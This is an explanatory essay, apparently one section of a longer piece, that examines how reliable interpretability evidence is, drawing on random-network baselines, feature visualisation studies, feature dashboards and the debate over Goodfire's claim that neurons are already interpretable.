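A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. High entropy alone proves little, because a feature that responds to unrelated words has it too. Features with both high entropy and a high label score were more informative, because one description correctly predicted their activity on many different words. The trained model had such features, whereas in the random models scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

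Random networks can produce readable features because they pass along structure that the text already has. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros that records which words or properties are present, and D holds a direction for each. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same list, so a sparse autoencoder can find the new directions as easily as the old. In toy experiments, random networks also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result comes from preserving structure and how much from this added sparsity, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

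Other methods pass the control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without a sparse autoencoder. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold for discovery in random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in a random version of Mistral. A separate search that started without candidates found one "feature" in the random Mistral, which grouped "widely", "itched" and "installed". The experiment used one random seed, so it gives little information about how much the count varies.

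### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the instrument, the sparse autoencoder, instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma 2. In some they fixed every feature's direction at random values, and in others they did the same to the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a looser version, the directions could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

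In the main comparison, the baselines were close to ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit facts, such as which country Paris is in.

The looser version, which is less random than it sounds, accounts for much of this. Two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but a direction allowed to turn by up to 37 degrees can go from no similarity with a useful direction to a cosine similarity of 0.6. The editing score fell to around 0.6 when the directions were fully fixed, and only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7 when the activation weights were fixed. Training the autoencoder clearly matters, though less than a reader would assume from high scores.

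At one sparsity setting, a dictionary with random directions matched the ordinary one at identifying a concept from a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the dictionary's size, since a few of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, so they could check the autoencoders' results. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real models, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions while accounting for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. They describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

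### The dead salmon

Brain researchers had a similar problem earlier. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. For each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, the analysis compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. This analysis highlighted a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

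A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of one in a thousand, noise alone should make about 130 of them look active. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient thresholds. Yet about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal NeuroImage reported results without a correction. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

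*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the language model BERT random weights, so that it has learned nothing, and runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the analysis finds the main directions in which the activations vary and tests whether each one correlates with the reviewer's opinion. A grid of the results, with a coloured cell for each correlation that passes the usual 5% threshold, looks like a map of where the network represents sentiment. The demonstration deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, which would probably remove the coloured cells.

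Correction doesn't solve the harder cases. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the real, trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, which might seem to show that the network had learned to represent it. The paper then trained probes on 100 random versions of BERT and calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

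No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. The input words already carry much of the information (a review that contains "terrible" is probably negative), and a random network doesn't destroy that information. The same test gave more support to a claim about geography, because probes for the coordinates of places worked clearly better on the final layers of a trained Pythia model than on random layers with the same embeddings.

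### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a deeper problem called non-identifiability, in which the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Its smallest example is a system that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, into two internal values A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit diagram that contains only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that contains only B. Preferring simpler diagrams doesn't help to choose between them, because they are equally simple.

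Interventions do help rule out diagrams. Setting X to 0 and forcing A to 1 makes the system output 1, but the diagram with only B predicts 0. Forcing B instead rules out the diagram with only A in the same way, which leaves the diagram with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate diagrams, so a neat diagram may beat every random network and still be one of many that fit.

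Feature dictionaries have a similar problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports how often features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms of words, but together they cover much the same region of activation space in each run. A dashboard for one of these unstable features may therefore show an arbitrary direction within a reproducible region.

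*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a standard for reporting. Researchers should state which behaviour and inputs an explanation covers, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how well the best one fits. If several fit equally well, they should publish all of them. They should also report how results vary with random seeds and datasets, compare the results with those from suitable random networks, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The comparison need not be large, since by the formula above 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

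The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn mostly defend exploration, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

### Choosing from thousands of pictures

Suppose 1% of features look striking by chance in a network that has learned nothing. An author with a dictionary of 10,000 features would then have 100 striking ones to choose from, and a figure showing the best six would look impressive.

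Now suppose that half the features look striking in a network that has learned a lot. If someone draws one feature at random and it looks striking, that favours learning by 50 to 1. If the author picked the feature because it looks striking, the ratio is roughly 1 to 1, since the author could have found one in either network. The picture is the same in both cases, so a reader who isn't told how the author chose it cannot know how strong the evidence is.

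Hooke's picture of cells is good evidence even if he chose his best specimen, because the chance of a fluke, multiplied by the number of specimens he might have examined, is still close to zero. The largest feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features, so a one-in-a-million fluke should turn up in it about 34 times.

The rate of flukes is unknown until someone measures it, which can be done with a random network. If someone inspects 10,000 features from random networks and finds none that look striking, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That would allow roughly 10,000 flukes in the dictionary of 34 million features. A fair figure would show the best features from the trained network beside the best from a random one, chosen by the same person from the same number of candidates.

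Bennett and colleagues distinguish multiple testing from another error, in which researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then report that correlation as a finding. The selection inflates the correlation. The same problem arises when someone picks a feature because its examples fit a label and then cites the fit as support for the label. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the feature on one set of texts and measuring the fit on another.

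### From structure to a learned concept

A striking picture can establish the weak claim that a network has some structure. The "trainers" feature establishes this for the random network, which did have a direction that was active on that word.

A claim that a network learned the pattern in a picture needs a comparison with pictures from random networks, chosen by the same rules. Pictures of the curve-detector weights depend on this comparison less than most. A network's weights start as random numbers, and displaying them involves no input, so training is the only plausible source of an elaborate pattern.

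The claim "the network learned this concept" also requires the concept to be named correctly, and comparison with a random network cannot establish that. Heap and colleagues show a feature from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, labelled as being about economic development and business. In all three of the passages that activate it most strongly, the feature is active on the word "Development". Training may well have shaped this feature, but the passages are equally consistent with a feature for economic growth and a feature for one capitalised word.

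## Does an optimised image show what a neuron responds to?

An optimised image may show what a neuron responds to when photographs can't. If the photographs that most excite a neuron all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to dogs, to fur or to grass, and the photographs can't show which because all three appear together. An image built from scratch to excite the neuron should include grass only if grass raises the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) gave this as a main reason for computing images instead of searching a dataset for them.

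### From noise to a picture

To get from random noise to the finished image, the program uses the gradient of the chosen activation, which lists each pixel's effect on it, much as the simplest saliency maps do for an output score. At each step it moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the goal as

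x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the activation on image x, and x* is the image that makes it as large as possible. In practice the program stops somewhere short of the maximum.

Researchers also choose what *a* stands for. It can be one neuron at one position, the score for a class such as "dog", or the average over a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. Olah and colleagues mostly used channels. A pattern raises a channel's average more if it appears all over the image, so these pictures tend to look like wallpaper.

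Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the usual remedy for static as

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x), the regulariser, measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how heavily that is penalised. Suppose some static has an activation of 12 and an R of 30, while a picture of a furry ear has an activation of 5 and an R of 4. With λ = 0, the static scores higher, 12 to 5. With λ = 0.5, the ear scores higher, 3 to −3, even though the network is the same.

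Other constraints disturb the image between steps or limit which images the program can produce. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, limits the possible images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes a more recent method of this kind, which hardly maximises an activation at all.

| Constraint | What the program does | Effect on the look | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothing | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Less static, softer shapes | Weakens real edges too |
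| Random movement | Shifts, turns and resizes the image slightly before each step | Patterns that survive small movements | Deeper networks need more of it |
| Fourier and colour adjustment | Adjusts waves of different widths instead of separate pixels, and separates colours that usually vary together | Broader shapes, less fine noise | Fine noise returns in deep networks |
| MACO | Gives each wave its average strength in photographs and adjusts only its phase, or alignment | A photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail | Excludes images without that balance |
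| Image generator | Searches only among images that a second network can produce | Almost photographic objects | Hard to tell what came from the generator |
| VITAL | Matches activations in earlier layers to those that reference photographs produce | Recognisable objects, less repetition | Depends on the reference photographs |

For most of their images, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of optimisation. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The researchers chose these numbers because they gave good pictures.

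Over time, the constraints have relied more and more on natural images. When VITAL draws a picture for a neuron inside the network, it uses the patches of photographs that excite the neuron most as references. Görgün and colleagues object to image generators because nobody can tell what the generator contributed, but a similar objection could be made to the patches in their own method. Using patches also gives up part of the original argument for optimisation, since patches of dog photographs can reintroduce the grass into the picture. To limit this, VITAL gives less weight to activations that contribute little to the chosen neuron.

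### Offert's objection

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that making an optimised image involves interpretation, in a technical sense, before anyone looks at it. A network's internal state is a point in a space with too many dimensions to picture. To make it visible, researchers first reduce it to two or three dimensions and then regularise it towards natural images. The state may also match no human concept. Offert calls such a state a "non-concept", which people can describe only in terms of other things.

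Offert's example is a Yahoo classifier that separates pornographic from harmless pictures. The researcher Gabriel Goh generated images along the whole range of its scores. Hills, streams and pleasant scenery appeared at the least pornographic end. Goh thought the developers had probably supplied such scenes as negative examples during training. "Not pornography" has no natural picture, so the picture came from the training data. Offert takes this as a warning about bias, and recommends showing many images instead of one. But the method also succeeded here, because Yahoo had released the model without its training data and the images suggested what that data contained. The image generator Goh used can't fully explain the scenery, because it also produced the images at the other end of the range.

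Offert and Peter Bell later developed the objection into the concept of perceptual bias, the gap between how people reasonably expect a machine vision system to see and how it represents the visual world. Constraints make an optimised image legible by replacing the network's bias with a human one. Offert and Bell therefore hold that the more legible an image is, the less it represents the network, and they regard these images as illustrations rather than traces.

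An experiment by Fel and colleagues shows this trade-off in one network. With all of MACO's constraints, the images raised the score of their class to about 5. When the researchers stopped cropping the images at random, the score rose to 8.2, and when they also stopped adding noise, it rose to 11.7, more than twice the score with all the constraints. At each step the images became less like photographs by two measures.

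A picture isn't more informative just because it activates a neuron more strongly. Static that never occurs in a photograph may activate the neuron very strongly but reveal little about how it responds to ordinary images. Researchers can test whether a constraint on the optimisation helps or distorts by measuring how well people can use the resulting picture to predict what the neuron does on real inputs.

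### Predictions from optimised images and photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well optimised images show what the middle layers of a network respond to. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across an image. The study used Inception V1, the network for which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine with the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

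In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs from the dataset. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one image that strongly excited the neuron, accuracy fell to 64% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Publications often print a single optimised image, so 64% is probably the closest estimate of what their readers can learn from it.

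Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear images were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiments had so few participants that they could have missed small effects, but the gap between optimised images and photographs was large.

Testing people on photographs may favour those who have just studied photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain what networks do with natural images. Photographs are also the obvious alternative to optimised images, since anyone with the dataset can look up those that activate a neuron most strongly without choosing a regulariser. And if optimised images isolate the cause of an activation more precisely, as their advocates say, they should help people with photographs too. The objection is stronger when researchers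 have a different purpose, since optimisation can work without the training data and can find inputs unlike anything in a dataset.

If an optimised image isolates what causes a channel to activate, it should be most helpful for predicting how changing a photograph affects the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. The experiment had 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials, of which the researchers analysed 7,350 after quality checks.

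Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% with optimised ones. With ordinary photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch, they scored between 66% and 67%. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible gave 63% without any reference images. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

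Optimised images therefore did only as well as photographs in this task, which tested the advantage they were supposed to have. A square of fixed size may cover several possible causes at once, so a more precise intervention might still reveal a difference.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on their MACO images. They recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174, each of whom judged 57 pairs of partly covered photographs across three networks. People did not do significantly better with the older images of Olah and colleagues than with no images. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 or 2.5, depending on whether a mask hid their unimportant regions. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 75%.

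That is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method. It doesn't show that MACO images are better than photographs, because no group saw reference photographs. The test also used only output units, which stand for known classes such as llamas and broccoli. A participant who recognised a llama in the optimised image could choose the copy that showed more of the llama. Hidden neurons have no predefined class for participants to recognise in this way. The researchers also excluded 17 people who had scored significantly below chance. Some may have misunderstood the question, but the images may have misled others.

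### Larger networks and weaker activations

Newer, larger networks might have clearer neurons, since they have more room to give each concept its own neuron. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for neurons and channels from nine models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and channels.

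With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. None was easier to interpret than Inception V1, by then almost ten years old, and some of the newest were harder. People scored higher with photographs than with optimised images on every model tested with both. Optimised images from a model trained to resist small, deceptive changes to its input were clearly more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but photographs were still far better.

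All of these tests were deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of a neuron's activations. For two of the models, the researchers also tried photographs from the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred excites the neuron more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images, and it also fell sharply with reference photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the neuron strongly, and the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of separate behaviour at the very top. A claim such as "this neuron detects dog ears" normally covers these slightly weaker cases, but the optimised images gave people almost no help with them.

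### Different routes to the same activation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, left out the human viewer and compared activations inside Inception V1. They made optimised images for its output units, because nobody disputes what those should respond to. At each layer they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class. They then rescaled the result:

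(s_optimised − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

A value of 1 means that the layer processes an optimised image of a cat much like a photograph of a cat, and a value of 0 means that it processes the image like an unrelated photograph, such as one of a pizza. The value stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these optimised images don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that an optimised cat may differ from a photograph in colour or texture, which would affect the early layers. But many middle layers have neurons that respond to parts of objects. Whiskers that a person can see in the optimised image should excite the same neurons in those layers as whiskers in a photograph.

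The conclusion is too broad to rest on a check of one network and one method. Using images from the same method, Borowski's participants predicted activations in the middle layers much better than chance. Both results can be true, because an image can give a person a useful clue even if it activates the neuron through an unusual path in the network. The check does undermine the stronger claim that the image shows the steps by which the network recognises a cat. Anyone who can edit a network can also make its optimised images misleading while barely changing how it processes photographs.

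### What the strongest image leaves open

Even a perfect optimised image shows a neuron's activation for only one input. Suppose an image has just two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Whatever the weights, the activation is highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. A neuron with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore has the same optimised image as one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. But if only the first pixel is white, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

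Geirhos and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose someone knows a neuron's most and least exciting images and its activation on each. If they guess that its activation on a new image is the midpoint of that range, they will be wrong by at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Better optimisation won't help, because the proof already assumes that the optimisation finds the true maximum.

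The two images are reliable only if the user knows something else about the neuron. They fully determine how it responds if its activation is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. If the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, and the user knows how slowly, the two images can at least indicate whether the activation for another image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Few users know such things about a neuron in a real network. But the theorem concerns guarantees, and the images may usually be more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. The experiments with people are a better guide to how well the images work in practice.

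Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside examples from a dataset. Olah and colleagues took a similar approach in 2017. The optimised image for one channel had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, with a penalty for resembling each other. Some had no eyes, and one had curves that bent upwards, so they changed their guess to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as a dog's coat.

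## What does a feature dashboard leave out?

A feature dashboard mainly shows examples from a dataset rather than optimised images, and it is often the only evidence a reader sees for a feature's label.

### One dashboard, panel by panel

The public website Neuronpedia has a dashboard for each of 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder found about three-quarters of the way through the layers of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to examine some of these features, including feature 13143.

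A feature dashboard mostly shows passages that activate the feature. For feature 13143, the active words in these passages include "station", "static" and "Stanford", so a reader naturally concludes that the feature responds to words that begin with "sta".

Another language model usually writes the feature's label, and often a model then scores it. In one common test, the scorer uses the label to separate passages that activate the feature from passages chosen at random. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can score about as well as those from trained ones, even though a high score makes a label look well tested.

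The histogram counts how often the feature takes each value above zero. Weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones, which tempts readers to dismiss the weak ones as noise. The histogram doesn't show which texts produced the activations. It also omits any passage where the feature should have been active but wasn't, because the feature's value there is zero.

The output panel lists the words whose scores rise or fall most when the feature is active. Software calculates the list by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each word. This calculation skips all the later layers, in this case the last quarter of the model, and those layers may use the feature for something other than changing these words' scores. Readers still tend to take the list as what the feature makes the model write.

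All of these panels can be accurate and still give the wrong idea of feature 13143, which is not active on the word "state". A different feature, 13256, is active only on "state". One of the three researchers noticed this when comparing the examples for the two features. Feature 13143's dashboard alone couldn't have shown it, because a dashboard only displays text that activates the feature.

### Precision and sensitivity

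Suppose a dataset has a million passages, and a feature labelled "medical advice" is active on 1,000 of them. The label fits all of the top 20 examples but only 300 of the 1,000. In the whole dataset, 2,000 passages contain medical advice.

| | Medical advice | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature active | 300 | 700 |
| Feature inactive | 1,700 | 997,300 |

Precision is the share of activating passages that fit the label, and sensitivity is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature:

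precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

sensitivity = 300 / 2,000 = 15%

Although the dashboard would look perfect, a company that used the feature to detect medical advice would miss 1,700 of the 2,000 passages it was looking for, and 700 of every 1,000 alarms would be false.

Low precision is fairly easy to discover. If a feature's precision is about 30%, only about six of 20 randomly sampled activating passages would fit the label, so a dashboard that samples from the whole range of activations would reveal the problem. Low sensitivity is harder to discover, because a sample of activating passages can't include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

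The usual label score doesn't help much either. Only 1,700 of the 999,000 inactive passages (about 0.17%) contain medical advice, so a test that used 50 random inactive passages would have roughly an 8% chance of including at least one with medical advice.

### From BERT's neurons to sensitivity tests

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early description of this problem in the language model BERT, calling it an "interpretability illusion". A neuron's strongest examples seemed to share one simple concept, but its strongest examples from another dataset could suggest a different one. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, still list this dependence on the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from studying single neurons.

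Features from sparse autoencoders were supposed to be cleaner, but they can have poor sensitivity too. A feature may miss passages that fit its label because the label is too broad, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, including the ten strongest, and asked a language model to write ten new passages of the same kind. If the originals mentioned watermelons, for example, so did the new ones. They counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

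They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. But of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, 23 on at most a fifth, and eight on none. For three of those eight, the test may have been flawed, because the new passages began with the text meant to activate the feature and so gave the model no earlier context.

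The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blind check on features with high label scores. Annotators rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples, so poor imitation explains little of the result.

About 6% of the features with high label scores were active on half or fewer of the new passages. The true share may be higher, because the features tested were probably simpler than average. Tian and colleagues had sampled 10,000 features but dropped almost four-fifths, either because they were too rare or because shortened copies of the features' own examples often failed to activate them. In early trials, the researchers also gave the writing model the feature's label, and the new passages then activated the feature less often. They thought this was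 because some labels were too general.

Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics, for example, may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a narrower algebra feature is active instead. Training encourages this by penalising extra active features. Larger dictionaries also tend to have more readable features, so a researcher who judges dictionaries by their dashboards could easily prefer a less sensitive one.

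### Failures of automatic labels

DECODE, the program that Kim and colleagues built, helps researchers find out what is wrong with a feature or its label. Three language models each label every feature, and three tests score each label. The researcher then sees examples from across the feature's whole activation range, along with the phrases the labels agree on.

Some labels omit part of the pattern. A label may give the topic of the passages but not the prefix that all the active words share, or give the words but not the kind of document they all occur in. Other features are active on passages that have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues call this noisy activation. No label is right for such a feature, though a labelling model can still produce a plausible phrase. In the "sta" case, the labels were accurate, but the two features divided the words between them arbitrarily.

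Kim and colleagues compared the researchers' verdicts with those of a simple automatic procedure that used only label scores and the similarity between features. On a reference set of 233 features, the automatic procedure correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% as well-explained. The three researchers' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87% of them. In each session, a classifier extended one researcher's verdicts to features the researcher hadn't inspected. On the reference set, the classifier was much less accurate than the researcher.

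The 58% comes from a reference set that favoured features that were hard to classify, so it is not an error rate for labels in general. One author also decided the correct answers after reading a language model's reasoning. The researchers' sessions had the opposite fault as well, rejecting 25–45% of the features that the reference set counted as well explained. Still, the automatic procedure passed most of the features for which no label could be right, which are the ones a reader would most want a label score to catch.

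One researcher read the phrases from the labels before looking at the examples. For a feature whose labels agreed on "missing", the researcher found few matches and rejected the labels, then accepted them after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same researcher reversed two other verdicts similarly. Kim and colleagues regard this as anchoring, in which what people read first influences how they judge the rest, and recommend looking for a pattern before reading the label. The final verdicts may have been correct, but a dashboard with its label at the top exposes every reader to the same influence. Another researcher wanted to type in new text to see whether it activated the feature, which would test sensitivity directly.

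### Attention heads on ordinary text

Starting from a narrow task can also mislead researchers. An attention head is a part of a language model that, at each token, selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a dashboard for these heads and use it to examine several in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

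Earlier work had found an attention head that helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776, and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These examples, and a breakdown of what the head was computing on them, suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the team tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

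Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. It seems to help the model repeat relevant material from earlier in the text, which includes choosing an answer. Luger and colleagues suspect that this head does have one general job, but they can't yet describe that job precisely enough to test the idea. So studying a head on a narrow task can also make it seem more specialised than it is.

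A third head's pattern was hard to see in the examples but became clear in controlled sentences. The head's strongest tokens were mostly places, with no obvious rule. The team wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. When the researchers returned to the ordinary examples with this rule in mind, many still didn't clearly fit.

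These are only a few heads from one model, and the team chose them partly because they were interesting. Others can now look for more cases on Neuronpedia. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces pages there for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Goodfire's neuron atlas

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an illustrated essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view. Researchers long cited one neuron in Inception V1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article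 in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata proposes that neurons usually grow by adding related meanings. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then added "diy" and then "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

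The new estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and people might disagree about whether these are all the same subject. Someone looking for a link between cats and cars will probably find one, so the V-shape explanation needs a test on new images. If the explanation is right, the neuron should respond to suitable V shapes in images with neither a cat nor a car.

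A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November with an atlas of neurons that anyone can browse. A visitor who opens page after page of neurons with short, fitting descriptions will probably conclude that the network is orderly. The evidence for that conclusion comes from the paper's tests, in which AI agents experimented on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote the descriptions. As with the older scientific atlases, the pages are most useful to people who know how their makers chose and checked what is on them.

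In the detection test, a second model received a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons, but random text is an easy comparison, and passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder test. The same accuracy would also produce many false positives for a neuron that is rarely active. If a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the second model is right about 95% of both the active and the inactive ones, it would find 95 of the 100 but also pick out about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct.

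The simulation test is more demanding because a description has to be right about when the neuron is active and how strongly, and errors count in proportion to their effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The result applies only to strong activations, though, and leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained.

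The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This confirms that a description includes something that activates the neuron, but the neuron may also respond to other things. For example, the paper documents a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role related to tornadoes, which a short list of top examples could easily miss.

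Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions, which mix many neurons and so have no special place in the network's design. If agents could describe random directions just as well, success with neurons would mostly reflect patterns in the text and the agents' skill at finding them. To support the argument that neurons are natural units, neurons therefore have to score well and do clearly better than random directions.

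Most of a neuron's activations are weak, but Tigges and colleagues argue that the weak ones have little effect on the model's predictions. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that holds generally, a description that covers only the strong activations is much less misleading than the medical-advice example suggests.

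inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how far this generalises by applying the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Within several families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still far more than the 7.8% in the Goodfire paper. The number of neurons needed for each token rose, however, and was about twenty times as large in the biggest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Someone who wants to explain a prediction by reading neuron descriptions would therefore have more to read in a larger model, even if every description were correct.

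Other critics had responded to the essay before the companion paper appeared. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook significantly. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

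The companion paper answers part of Potts's objection, because its tests could have failed. It does less to answer Hilton's, since a correct description of each neuron would not explain how thousands of them together produce the network's output.

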